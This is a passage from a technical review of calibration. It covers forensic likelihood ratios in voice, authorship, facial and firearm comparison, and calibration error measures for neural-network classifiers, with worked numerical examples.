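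Morrison's bi-Gaussianized method, published in 2024, is meant for scores that are not linearly related to the log LR. It first recalibrates the scores in an ordinary way, calculates Cllr, and finds the pair of perfectly calibrated normal distributions with that Cllr. It then matches scores to log LRs by rank. A score higher than 90% of the others, with same-source and different-source comparisons weighted equally, gets the log LR that is higher than 90% of the values in the target distributions.

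On real voice recordings, this method and logistic regression both had a Cllr of about 0.17. In simulations with 50 or 100 speakers, logistic regression was usually slightly better but occasionally much worse. Morrison argues that this method is better calibrated because its LRs are closer to the Gaussian target. That closeness is weak evidence of better calibration, since calibrated LRs need not be Gaussian and the ranking step ignores which pairs are same-source. On data from 320 glass sources, the method produced an LR of about 10¹⁵, whereas the empirical upper bound for the same data was about 34,000.

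### Should the court see a calibration metric?

The consensus recommends that systems be well calibrated, but not that practitioners report a calibration metric. This agrees with Morrison's view that courts need a justified choice of model and data rather than such a metric. He adds that a metric would not have helped in any of the casework examples above. An expert reviewing a report for the other side also usually lacks the software and data to calculate one.

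But the fact that nobody else can calculate the metric is also a reason for the original laboratory to report it. Barlow and colleagues say that additional tests must show whether the recalibration data were sufficient, and they cite earlier work in which an LR counts as valid evidence only if it is well calibrated. A description of the model and data cannot show whether a straight line fits the scores, and a straight line did not fit Morrison's skewed scores. A metric could show this, and confidence bounds for each range of LRs could show it better, but only for the kind of data tested, so the court still needs the description of the data to know whether the result is relevant.

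A related dispute concerns experts who compare voices by ear and with acoustic measurements. *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists*, a reply to a 2023 article by Morrison, rejects the idea that there is only one acceptable way to validate a voice comparison method. It defends competency tests of the individual expert and argues that Morrison's position contradicts the consensus. But competency tests have the same weakness as tests of software if the test recordings are easier to compare than those in the case.

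### Japanese blogs: combining seven systems

In *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026) compared blog posts by 2,287 authors, using two posts of about 1,000 characters from each. They divided the authors into five batches. In each of five experiments, they used two batches for training, one for checking the language models during training, one for recalibration and one for testing. They rotated the batches between experiments, and no author was in more than one group at a time.

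Five of Ghatpande and colleagues' seven systems count features of style, such as pairs of characters or the characters before commas. The other two use neural language models to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how similar the two lists are. These similarity scores ignore typicality. Ghatpande and colleagues acknowledge this theoretical objection but say they had too few texts per author to use a method that accounts for typicality.

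They combined the systems by logistic regression with a separate weight for each score:

ln LR = a + b₁ × score₁ + b₂ × score₂ + …

Multiplying the systems' LRs would count the same evidence more than once, because the scores are correlated. The regression learns weights that account for the correlation, and recalibrates at the same time.

| System | Cllr |
|---|---|
| Pairs of characters | 0.471 |
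| Word embeddings | 0.388 |
| These two combined | 0.346 |
| Best combination (five systems) | 0.325 |
| All seven systems | 0.329 |

Most of the improvement comes from combining two very different systems. The best combination did slightly better than all seven systems combined, but the difference may be due to chance, since Ghatpande and colleagues chose that combination from 120 by its results.

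The best combination had a Cllr-cal of 0.033, about 10% of its Cllr, and overfitting by PAV may explain part of that value. Ghatpande and colleagues conclude that the combination is very well calibrated. But its largest same-author LR was about 10²⁸, which they call implausible and a sign of instability. Cllr-cal does not detect this error, because an enormous LR in favour of the correct hypothesis receives almost no penalty. The largest different-author LR was about 65, while the same-author LRs had a geometric mean of about 77. Many same-author LRs were therefore in a range where the test had no different-author pairs.

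The texts were also all blog posts from one platform, written within a year of each other. A real case might compare an email with a social-media post, and Ghatpande and colleagues expect the system to perform worse with such mismatches.

### English texts: LRs without recalibration data

Barlow and colleagues try to avoid needing recalibration data. They start from LambdaG, a method that replaces words that reveal the topic with their parts of speech. It calculates the probability of each word in the disputed text given the words before it, once with a model of the suspected author's grammar and again with models built from other people's texts. The score is the sum of the log ratios of these probabilities over all the words.

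These scores look like log LRs but greatly overstate the evidence. Many are between 50 and 100, the highest is above 3,300, and their Cllr is above 1 on every corpus in an earlier study. Barlow and colleagues suspect that repetition is to blame. If a writer uses the same phrase ten times, LambdaG counts it ten times, although the later uses add little new evidence. They propose two corrections:

- The square-root correction divides the score by the square root of the number of words and punctuation marks in the disputed text.
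- The hapax correction multiplies the score by the proportion of these that occur only once in the text. (A word that occurs only once is called a hapax legomenon.)

For a disputed text with 1,000 words and marks, of which 50 occur only once, a score of 40 becomes 1.3 with the square-root correction and 2.0 with the hapax correction.

Barlow and colleagues compared the corrections with logistic regression on 15 collections of English texts. These are the Cllr values for some of the 12 collections on which they used the full texts:

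| Texts | Logistic regression | Square-root correction | Hapax correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 0.888 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| News articles | 0.808 | 0.804 | 0.856 |
| Enron emails | 0.518 | 0.505 | 0.479 |
| Wikipedia discussions | 0.459 | 0.579 | 0.474 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.302 | 0.437 | 0.313 |
| Chat logs | 0.219 | 0.253 | 0.226 |
| Mean of all 12 collections | 0.551 | 0.590 | 0.548 |

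The hapax correction did about as well as logistic regression without using any recalibration data. With all 15 collections weighted equally, it matched or beat logistic regression in 45% of tests. It failed when the known author's text had only about 100 words, because nearly every word in a text that short is new.

In the remaining three collections, Barlow and colleagues varied the length of the texts. Logistic regression sometimes had a Cllr above 1 on emails and tweets, where it had only 40 and 60 training comparisons. On long emails, its Cllr fell below 0.005, while that of the square-root correction never fell below 0.04. When all the disputed texts have about the same length, the square-root correction divides every score by nearly the same number, which hardly changes their order. The two methods therefore discriminate almost equally well, and nearly all of the correction's 0.04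 must come from poor calibration.

Neither correction has a mathematical justification yet, and Barlow and colleagues have tested them only on English. They say an analyst would still have to validate the corrections for each case. The corrections therefore remove the need for recalibration data, but the analyst still needs test data that resemble the case, and those may be just as hard to find.

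## Face and firearm examiners: verbal conclusions against measured strength

Many forensic examiners report a phrase instead of a number. A facial examiner compares a still from a security camera with a photograph of a suspect, feature by feature, and may report "strong support for same person". A firearms examiner compares the marks on two bullets under a microscope and may report "identification". Such an examiner is an LR system that outputs phrases. We can test the examiner's calibration much as we would test a program's, if someone has specified which LRs each phrase stands for.

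### Verbal scales

A verbal scale assigns a range of LRs to each phrase. Aggadi, Zeller and Busey (2024), in *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, reproduce the scale of the Association of Forensic Science Providers:

| LR | Support for the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | weak |
| 10 to 100 | moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | strong |
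| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | very strong |

The boundaries are conventions, and other bodies set them differently. In *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*, Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues (2022) want every forensic discipline to use the same scale and experts to give the number before the phrase. Outside forensic science, the phrases usually stand for smaller LRs. In *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026) cite a statistics textbook that calls an LR of 30 to 100 "very strong evidence". They suspect that the very large LRs of DNA analysis influenced the forensic scales.

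Firearms examiners in the United States traditionally choose between "identification", three grades of "inconclusive" and "elimination". "Identification" is a conclusion about which gun fired the bullet, so it depends on the prior odds as well as the marks.

"Identification" therefore has no official LR, but there is some evidence of what people take it to mean. A draft US standard equates it with "extremely strong support for common source", and a US working group on DNA methods uses the weaker phrase "very strong support" for LRs above a million. In an earlier experiment by Busey and Klutzke, both examiners and laypeople took "identification" to be stronger than an LR of 100,000.

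### From phrases to likelihood ratios

To measure what a phrase is worth, researchers give examiners pairs of items whose origin the researchers know. These error-rate studies are also called black-box studies, because they record the examiners' answers but not how they reached them. The LR of a phrase is the share of same-source comparisons that receive it, divided by the share of different-source comparisons that receive it. Here is an invented study with 200 same-source and 400 different-source comparisons:

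| Conclusion | Same-source | Different-source | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support for same source | 120 | 4 | 0.60 / 0.01 = 60 |
| Support for same source | 50 | 20 | 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 |
| Inconclusive | 20 | 80 | 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5 |
| Support for different source | 8 | 136 | 0.04 / 0.34 = 0.12 |
| Strong support for different source | 2 | 160 | 0.01 / 0.40 = 0.025 |

This applies the definition of calibration to a phrase instead of a value v. If "strong" is meant to mean at least 1,000, these examiners overstate the evidence by a factor of at least 17. The table also shows that "inconclusive" can favour one side. These examiners choose it twice as often for different-source pairs as for same-source pairs, so it mildly favours different sources.

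The LR for the strongest phrase depends on only four wrong answers. If there had been no wrong answers, the simple ratio would be infinite, but by the rule of 3 the data would support an LR of only about 80. Researchers use several models for such small counts.

The simplest method adds a small imaginary count to every cell, which is equivalent to using a Dirichlet prior, a standard prior for a set of proportions. Warren and colleagues did this in a 2024 paper on several forensic disciplines. In the invented study, with no wrong answers in the top row, adding one imaginary answer to each cell would give an LR of about 240 for "strong support". Adding half an answer instead would give about 480, so the LR depends heavily on the prior when a count is zero.

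Aggadi, Zeller and Busey use an ordered probit model, which also gives a separate LR for each pair of items. In this model, each examiner's judgment of a pair is a point on a hidden scale of support for a common source. The points for one pair follow a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. The same thresholds divide the scale into the available conclusions for every pair.

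In the firearms study, the model sets the threshold for "elimination" at 1.5 and the threshold for "identification" at 4.5, and estimates the two thresholds between them. For one pair of bullets, 30 of 52 examiners (58%) said "identification" and two (4%) said "elimination". The fitted distribution has a mean of 4.88 and a standard deviation of 1.75, so 59% of it lies above 4.5 and 3% lies below 1.5.

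The next step averages the curves of all the same-source pairs and, separately, those of all the different-source pairs. The LR at any point on the scale is the ratio of the two average curves, and a pair's LR is the ratio at its own mean. For these bullets the LR is 5.4, which is the value of one typical examiner's impression of the pair. Knowing how all 52 examiners answered would be much stronger evidence, and in the firearms data the pairs' means completely separate same-source from different-source pairs.

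### Faces

Aggadi, Moreton and Busey applied the model to several existing sets of answers. The largest comes from a 2018 study led by Phillips at NIST, in which 57 forensic facial examiners judged 20 pairs of photographs. The researchers chose the pairs partly for difficulty; 12 showed the same person and eight showed different people. Examiners worked in their own laboratories with their usual tools and answered on a seven-point scale.

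For the same-person pair with the most support, 30 examiners chose "strong support" and 20 chose "support". The model gives this pair an LR of about 27. According to Aggadi, Moreton and Busey, "strong support" corresponds to LRs from 10,000 to 1,000,000 on the scale of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI). That range may be too high, since they also give a range of 100 to 10,000 for "very strong support" in ENFSI's own tests. The NIST scale had no numbers, so the comparison also assumes the examiners meant something similar by the phrase. But even if "strong" means only 1,000, it overstates this LR by a factor of nearly 40.

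The result hardly depends on the model. Adding up the published answers for all 20 pairs gives the LR of each phrase directly:

| Conclusion | Same person (684 answers) | Different people (456 answers) | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support for same person | 158 | 4 | 26 |
| Support for same person | 197 | 24 | 5.5 |
| Some support for same person | 182 | 34 | 3.6 |
| Neither | 59 | 39 | 1.0 |
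| Some support for different people | 48 | 101 | 0.32 |
| Support for different people | 28 | 150 | 0.12 |
| Strong support for different people | 12 | 104 | 0.077 |

The phrases are in the right order, and the neutral answer really is neutral, but the strong phrases suggest LRs that are too large. If "strong support for same person" corresponded to an LR of 1,000, we would expect it about 0.1 times among the 456 answers for different people, but it occurred four times, on four separate pairs. If the answers were independent, these counts would be compatible with an LR between about 10 and 100. The uncertainty is larger than that because there were only eight different-people pairs.

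ENFSI's proficiency tests of 2018 and 2022 used an 11-point scale with LR ranges printed beside the phrases, which leaves less doubt about what the examiners meant. The model's highest LR for any pair was about 50. For that pair, 32 of 60 examiners chose "extremely strong support", and 93% chose a phrase implying more than 50. Across the pairs with LRs above 1, the median share of examiners who overstated the evidence in this way was 75%. With a calibrated scale, it should be about half or less, because the model takes the LR from the middle of the examiners' distribution.

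Tests by two American providers gave somewhat higher values, up to 264 and 506. No pair in any of the tests reached 1,000.

The model could underestimate the LRs if its normal curves gave different-source pairs too much weight at the top of the scale. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey checked this against the NIST examiners' answers and found that, if anything, the curves gave these pairs too little weight there, which makes the LRs too high. A more serious limitation is that some of the tests concentrated on difficult photographs, such as those showing ageing or masked faces. One provider warns against using its results to infer examiners' accuracy. An examiner with two sharp, recent photographs might be justified in using a stronger phrase.

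### Bullets and cartridge cases

The firearms data come from an FBI study (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*). In it, 173 volunteers made 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases from three types of gun. Each comparison set paired one questioned item with two known items fired from a single gun.

Examiners said "identification" for 77% of same-source bullets and 0.79% of different-source ones, so Aggadi, Zeller and Busey calculate an LR of 97 for that conclusion. For cartridge cases the rates are 74% and 0.80%, and the LR is 92. Both values count as "moderate" on the scale above. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, an LR of 97 gives a probability of 9% that the gun fired the bullet, but someone who took "identification" to mean an LR of 100,000 would calculate 99%.

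Monson and colleagues use a beta-binomial model, in which each examiner has their own error rate, drawn from a fitted distribution. Their 95% interval for the rate of false identifications is 0.305% to 1.42% for bullets and 0.548% to 1.57% for cartridge cases. Dividing the rate of correct identifications by these limits gives LRs of roughly 54 to 250 for bullets and 47 to 135 for cartridge cases.

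The probit model gives widely different LRs to pairs for which most examiners said "identification". These LRs run from 5 to about 118,000 for bullet pairs and from 8 to about 800 for cartridge pairs. In one bullet pair with an LR of 8, 32 examiners said "identification", 15 said "inconclusive" and six said "elimination". A court that hears from just one of the 32 would not learn that 21 other examiners reached a different conclusion.

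The LR of 118,000 deserves little trust. All 26 examiners identified the pair it belongs to, and the model places that pair's mean at 9.5. But every point above 4.5 produces the same answer, so the LR is an extrapolation that depends on the shape of the normal curves. Aggadi, Zeller and Busey tried other curves and priors, many of which raised the highest LRs and lowered the small ones. The small LRs matter more to their argument because they show that a majority of examiners can say "identification" when the evidence is weak.

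Computer comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases have produced LRs between 10,000 and 10 billion. Aggadi, Zeller and Busey explain that their own study measures the value of examiners' conclusions rather than of the marks themselves. A program that uses more of the information in the marks could justify a larger LR, although values in the billions would be hard to verify, as they are for DNA.

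For casework, they suggest showing the examiner about six benchmark pairs with known LRs, ordered by support. The examiner would place the case among them, and a computer would interpolate its LR. Nobody has yet demonstrated this in their data, and an examiner could still place a case too high.

### Whose error rate?

In a commentary on the firearms study, Morrison (2025) welcomes the move towards LRs but objects that pooled answers do not give an LR that an examiner could present in a particular case. Suppose all examiners identify 80% of same-source pairs, but half of them wrongly identify 0.2% of different-source pairs and the other half 1.8%. An "identification" then has an LR of 400 from the first group and 44 from the second. The pooled data give an LR of 80, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. The FBI study suggests that examiners do differ in this way,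 because a limited number of them made most of the errors.

Few examiners have judged enough test pairs for an LR to be calculated from their results alone. Morrison proposes starting with a prior based on other examiners' results and updating it with the individual's. Suppose the prior is equivalent to 100 same-source comparisons with 75 identifications and 100 different-source comparisons with one, so the LR for an identification is 75. An examiner then judges 100 pairs of each kind and identifies 90 of the same-source pairs and none of the different-source pairs. The identification rates become 165/200 for same-source pairs and 1/200 for different-source pairs, which raises the LR to 165. If the examiner had judged ten times as many pairs with the same success rate, the LR would be 975.

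As with voices, the test pairs must also resemble the case, for example in the calibre of the ammunition. Morrison suggests a regression model with terms for the examiner, the conditions and their interaction. Where data are scarce, the model could draw on data from similar examiners and conditions. He also wants laboratories to hide test pairs in ordinary casework. In one study, firearms examiners answered "inconclusive" much more often when they realised that a case was a test. If that caution makes their identifications more reliable, tests they know about will overestimate the strength of an "identification" in casework.

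Aggadi and Busey replied that they aimed to compare the verbal scales with the strength of evidence in error-rate studies, not to produce LRs for particular examiners or cases. The reply, which Aggadi, Moreton and Busey summarise, is sound for the scales. A scale gives a phrase the same meaning whoever uses it, so data on many examiners are a reasonable test of it. The pooled LR may also be the right one for a juror who knows only that some qualified examiner said "identification" under conditions like those of the study, but it is no longer right for her once she learns that examiner's own record.

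*Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings* (2024) raises a different objection, that an LR for the word "identification" ignores the features that led to it. Even with perfect data on the individual examiner, a match on very rare marks would get the same LR as a match on common ones if the examiner used the same word for both.

### Can a likelihood ratio be wrong?

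If the juror's LR can properly change from 80 to 400 when she learns who the examiner is, it is unclear in what sense either value is the true LR. Forensic statisticians have argued about this for years.

On the subjectivist view, a probability expresses a person's uncertainty given what they know, and so does a ratio of two probabilities. Hicks and colleagues conclude that no LR is "correct" and that scientists "assign" LRs rather than estimate them. Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, supports this with the extreme case of having no relevant data. We then can't estimate how common a DNA profile is, but the LR is exactly 1, with no uncertainty. An LR is therefore a different kind of thing from an unknown quantity in nature.

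Suppose an analyst thinks, from all the available data, that the frequency of a matching profile is equally likely to be one in 100 or one in 1,000. The average of the two frequencies is 0.0055, so the LR is about 180. If a larger database then shows that the frequency is one in 1,000, the LR becomes 1,000. Meester regards the second LR as a different LR based on different data, rather than a more accurate version of the first.

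Lund and Iyer accept that LRs are personal but conclude that an expert should indicate how far the reported LR might be from a juror's own. Under Bayes' rule, a juror multiplies her prior odds by her own LR, and the theory does not require her to use an expert's. If the expert's LR is to serve as a measurement on her behalf, its "true value" is the LR she would reach after carefully reviewing the same evidence, and that value can differ between jurors.

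They propose that the expert state criteria for a plausible statistical model, calculate the LR under many models that meet them, and report the range. Repeating this under stricter and looser assumptions gives what they call an uncertainty pyramid. In their glass example, the data are the refractive indices of ten fragments from a broken window, five fragments from a suspect and 2,269 other glass samples. Changing only how much the analyst smooths the distribution of those samples gives LRs of 196, 184 and 72. In a simulated fingerprint example, the highest of 100,000 different-source scores was 36. For scores of 37 and 38, the range of plausible LRs had no upper limit.

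Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) replied with Good's argument that the value of evidence can depend only on the LR. Suppose the evidence has probability 0.8 under H1 and 0.02 under H2, a ratio of 40. Adding an irrelevant fact, such as a coin landing heads, halves the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.01 but should not change the value of the evidence. Only functions of the ratio are unchanged by every irrelevant fact. The argument is a good reason to express the value of evidence as an LR, but it does not settle whose probabilities should go into the ratio, which was Lund and Iyer's main point.

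In practice, the two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. *Response to "Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Evidence"* (2018), another reply to Lund and Iyer, states that everyone agrees a decision maker should not accept an expert's LR without further consideration. In *On the likelihood of 'encapsulating all uncertainty'* (2017), Martire, Edmond and colleagues also agree that coherent beliefs are neither right nor wrong, but complain that arguing about this distracts from whether an expert's beliefs are helpful.

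A calibration test is one way to find out, and none of these views makes it pointless. For a subjectivist, the test examines the scientist's record rather than any single LR. Hicks and colleagues insist on a "well calibrated" scientist and recommend tests on cases with known answers. They describe such a scientist as one who assigns large LRs when the prosecution is right and small ones when the defence is right, but this fits discrimination better than calibration. The facial examiners would largely fit the description, even though their strong phrases overstate the evidence. Hicks and colleagues also mention Turing's result that LRs for a false hypothesis average 1, which does concern calibration.

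Lund and Iyer argue that passing a test shows that a model is reasonable, but not that its LR is the one to use, because other models might also pass and give different LRs in the same case. Failing is more informative because it gives the juror a reason to reject the model.

Hannig and Iyer interpret calibration in terms of the recipient's own probabilities, and this interpretation also works for phrases. A juror who knows the results of the NIST face study, and thinks the case resembles it, might expect "strong support for same person" from 23% of examiners if the photographs show the same person and from 0.9% if they do not. Her LR for the phrase is then about 26, whatever value the official scale assigns to it. She needs the study's figures to work this out. Hannig and Iyer point out that test data with known answers are hard to find for LRs that experts assign by judgement, and for many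 kinds of expert opinion a juror would have no such figures.

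## Neural-network classifiers and language models: calibration error for stated probabilities

Machine-learning classifiers are much easier to test than forensic examiners, because their developers usually have thousands of examples with known answers. Most classifiers output probabilities instead of LRs. For example, a neural network that sorts photographs into 100 categories gives each category a probability, and these add up to 1. Researchers call the largest probability the network's confidence, and usually test only whether the network is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8, and likewise for other values. The standard measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy is the expected calibration error.

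### Computing the expected calibration error

A tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between the mean confidence and the share of correct predictions in each bin, and averages the gaps:

expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (n / N) × |share correct − mean confidence|

Here n is the number of predictions in the bin and N is the total number. These are the results of an invented classifier on 100 photographs:

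| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 12/20 = 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21/30 = 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 50 | 0.96 | 42/50 = 0.84 | 0.12 |

The error is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.09, which many papers would write as 9%. The calibration term of the Brier score uses the same gaps but squares them.

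### Overconfident image classifiers and temperature scaling

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that this was no longer true of the best image classifiers. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The expected calibration error was 4.9% for LeNet and 16.5% for the ResNet.

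Guo and colleagues favour the explanation that training makes networks overconfident. Training minimises the logarithmic score on the training images, and once a network classifies nearly all of these correctly, it can lower the score further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the logarithmic score on the same images got worse. Deeper and wider networks were also more overconfident, although Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown that size is the cause.

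Their remedy, temperature scaling, has a single parameter. Before a network states probabilities, it computes a raw score z for each class. Temperature scaling divides all of these scores by the same number T:

probability of class k = exp(z_k / T) / sum over all classes j of exp(z_j / T)

A network with raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for three classes normally gives the first class a probability of 0.94. Dividing the scores by T = 2 lowers that probability to 0.74. The developer chooses the T that gives the best logarithmic score on held-out data. The division does not change the order of the classes, so the network's accuracy stays the same.

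For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. More flexible methods did worse. Isotonic regression reduced the error only to 5.0%, and a method that fitted about 10,000 parameters to 5,000 held-out images increased it to 25.5%.

With two classes, dividing the scores by T divides the log odds by T. At even prior odds, this also divides every log LR by T. Temperature scaling can therefore correct LRs that are consistently too extreme or consistently too weak, but not LRs that are consistently too large. Ferrer and Ramos similarly found that temperature scaling could not fix simulated classifiers that assumed the wrong class frequencies, while a method that also adds a constant for each class could.

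Later image classifiers are not all overconfident. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, cites work by Minderer and colleagues, who found that a network's structure affected calibration more than its size did. They also found that recent networks were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions (the sliding filters that ResNets use). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision-making models, still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective way to recalibrate a trained network.

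### Bins, chance and cancellation

The expected calibration error depends on the number of bins, which its definition does not fix. In *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) tried many numbers of bins on an 18-layer ResNet, using a version of the error that weights bins by width instead of by number of predictions. For 1,300 photographs of one species, the night snake, the error ranged from roughly 0.1 to 0.4. For all 1.28 million photographs in the collection, the number of bins made much less difference. They point out that an analyst can fudge a result, on purpose or by accident, through the choice of bins.

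Much of the variation comes from chance gaps, which inflate this measure just as they inflate the calibration term of the Brier score. If the invented classifier above had been perfectly calibrated, with the same confidences, its expected score on 100 photographs would still have been about 0.045, half of what it scored. With 10,000 photographs, this would fall to about 0.0045. But if the tester also narrowed the bins until each held a single prediction, a perfectly calibrated classifier would score about 0.23 however many photographs there were, because each outcome is 0 or 1 and so always differs from the confidence.

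The same bias affects the calibration error measured after temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins and 10,000 test images. With that setup, a perfectly calibrated network whose confidences were spread evenly over the bins would have a measured calibration error of about 1.2%. Real confidences cluster near 1, where chance produces smaller gaps between confidence and accuracy, but part of the 1.3% error that remains after temperature scaling is probably noise.

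Wider bins reduce this bias but create another, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. For example, a forecaster might give a 49% chance of rain on every wet day and 51% on every dry day, where half the days are wet. With ten equal bins, the two forecasts fall into different bins and the calibration error is 0.51. With five, they fall into the same bin, where the mean forecast and the frequency of rain are both 0.5, so the error is zero.

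The cancelling of opposite errors within a bin is a particular danger for LRs. At even prior odds, the top one of ten equal-width probability bins contains every LR above 9. An LR of 10,000 that should be 100 is wrong by only 0.0098 on the probability scale. An LR of 10 that should be 11.3 is wrong by about the same amount in the other direction, so a bin with equally many of each would have almost no gap.

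*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) simulated both biases and found that the number of bins that gives the least biased estimate grows with the sample size. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derived upper bounds on the bias and used them to find an optimal number of bins. These results help analysts choose how many bins to use, but published calibration errors computed with different numbers of bins remain hard to compare.

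### All classes but the top one

The usual version of the measure uses only the probability of the highest-ranked class. Suppose a diagnostic program gives each of 100 similar patients a probability of 0.70 for migraine, 0.25 for a tension headache and 0.05 for a brain haemorrhage. If 70 of them have migraine, 5 have a tension headache and 25 have a haemorrhage, the measured calibration error is zero, even though haemorrhage, the most dangerous diagnosis, is five times as common as the program predicted.

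Lane distinguishes two stricter requirements. Class-wise calibration applies the test to each class separately, which would expose the haemorrhage figure. Full calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be calibrated jointly, which is much harder to check because few predictions in a test set have similar lists.

An LR system has only two classes, so its tester can avoid the problem by binning the probability of H1. Some researchers use the top-class version even for two classes, which puts a probability of 0.9 for H1 in the same bin as 0.9 for H2. If all the LRs are too large, the system is overconfident when it favours H1 and underconfident when it favours H2, and the two errors partly cancel within the bin.

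### Measures that avoid bins

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prefer to add up the differences between outcomes and confidences. They sort the predictions from the lowest confidence to the highest, count a correct prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and calculate

C_k = (1/N) × sum of (outcome − confidence) over the first k predictions.

On a plot of C_k against k/N, the slope over any stretch is the average gap between accuracy and confidence there, so a calibrated classifier produces a nearly flat line. The overall measure is either the line's largest distance from zero or its vertical range. For the invented classifier, the line is at about zero after 20 predictions, −0.03 after 50 and −0.09 after 100.

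This measure has a known distribution for a calibrated classifier with many predictions. The largest distance from zero averages about 1.25 times the standard deviation of the line's end point. In the example, that standard deviation is 0.034, so a distance of 0.09 is 2.7 standard deviations. A calibrated classifier would produce a distance at least that large about 2% of the time. For the night snakes, the distance was 6.6 standard deviations. The measure also detects errors in opposite directions if each covers a long stretch of the scale, because the line moves away from zero before returning.

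Kernel methods replace each bin with a weighted average of nearby predictions, so that no prediction jumps from one group to another at a boundary. The analyst still has to choose how wide an area to average over. The smooth calibration error avoids this choice. Take any weighting function w of the stated probability p that stays between −1 and 1 and never changes by more than p does. The smooth calibration error is the largest value that such a function can give to

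average of w(p) × (outcome − p).

For the forecaster who says 49% and 51%, the weights for the two values can differ by at most 0.02, and the smooth calibration error is about 0.005. She would be calibrated if she moved each forecast by one percentage point, which the smooth error reflects and the binned values of 0.51 and zero do not. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024) uses the general result that, up to a constant factor, the smooth calibration error measures how far the predictions are from a calibrated set.

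Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend a reliability diagram based on PAV. This method has no settings to choose either, but it assumes that the true frequency never falls as the stated probability rises, and it overfits small test sets.

The last approach is to fit a recalibration model and ask whether it changes anything. Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, use the straight line

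ln(adjusted odds) = ln δ + γ × ln(stated odds).

The line leaves every probability unchanged if δ and γ are both 1, so testing calibration means testing whether both equal 1. For the invented classifier, the best fit is δ = 1.25 and γ = 0.45, which sharply lowers the high confidences. The outcomes are about 560 times as probable under the fitted line as under the stated probabilities. In a standard likelihood-ratio test, a calibrated classifier would produce an improvement this large only about 0.2% of the time.

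Guthrie and Franck prefer a Bayesian version, which penalizes the fitted line for its two free parameters. Their approximation divides the factor of 560 by the number of predictions, so the evidence for miscalibration is 5.6 to 1. Someone who began with even odds would still give calibration a probability of 15%. In their example of ice-hockey forecasts, a set of probabilities ranging from 26% to 78% had a 99% probability of being calibrated, and a set ranging from 10% to 91% had a 95% probability. Very different forecasts can therefore all have a high probability of being calibrated. With a very large sample, however, Lane notes that any real classifier will eventually fail a test of exact calibration, so the size of the error matters more than whether the classifier passes.

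### What a finite test cannot detect

Every method above assumes something about how calibration varies along the probability scale, and *T-Cal* (2022) proves that some such assumption is unavoidable. For example, suppose the scale is divided into slivers a trillionth wide, and a classifier's true accuracy is 10 percentage points above its confidence in half of them, chosen at random, and 10 points below in the rest. In a sample of 10,000 predictions, almost certainly no two fall in the same sliver. Each prediction is equally likely to come from a high sliver or a low one, so a prediction with a confidence of 0.7 is correct with probability 0.7, just as it would be for a calibrated classifier. The results are therefore practically indistinguishable from those of a calibrated classifier, and a test that wrongly fails 5% of calibrated classifiers will fail this one about 5% of the time.

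More data would not help in general, because for any sample size, some classifier is miscalibrated in slivers too fine for that sample to reveal. This *T-Cal* result is compatible with the proof by Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues that cumulative differences will eventually reveal any miscalibration. Their theorem applies to a fixed classifier as the sample grows, and the sample size needed can depend on the classifier.

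Real classifiers are unlikely to behave this way, and assuming that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence makes testing possible. PAV rules out the jagged classifier by requiring a curve that never falls, and Guthrie and Franck rule it out by requiring a straight line. The jagged classifier's smooth calibration error is close to zero, because changing its predictions by about a trillionth would calibrate it.

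Theorists have also found ways to remove the bias due to chance. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) uses squared gaps. Within each bin, it multiplies each prediction's error (outcome minus confidence) by the errors of the other predictions, but not by itself. In a calibrated classifier, the errors of two separate predictions are unrelated, so these products average zero. For the three bins of the invented classifier, this method reduces the average squared gap from 0.0102 to 0.0041, which means that more than half of the original value was the amount expected from chance alone.

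*V-ECE* (2026) keeps the absolute gaps but splits the data. It uses one part to determine whether the classifier seems overconfident or underconfident in each region, and the held-out part to measure the average gap in that direction. Choosing the wrong direction can only lower the estimate, so the method may underestimate miscalibration but does not overestimate it on average.

### Should calibration be a criterion at all?

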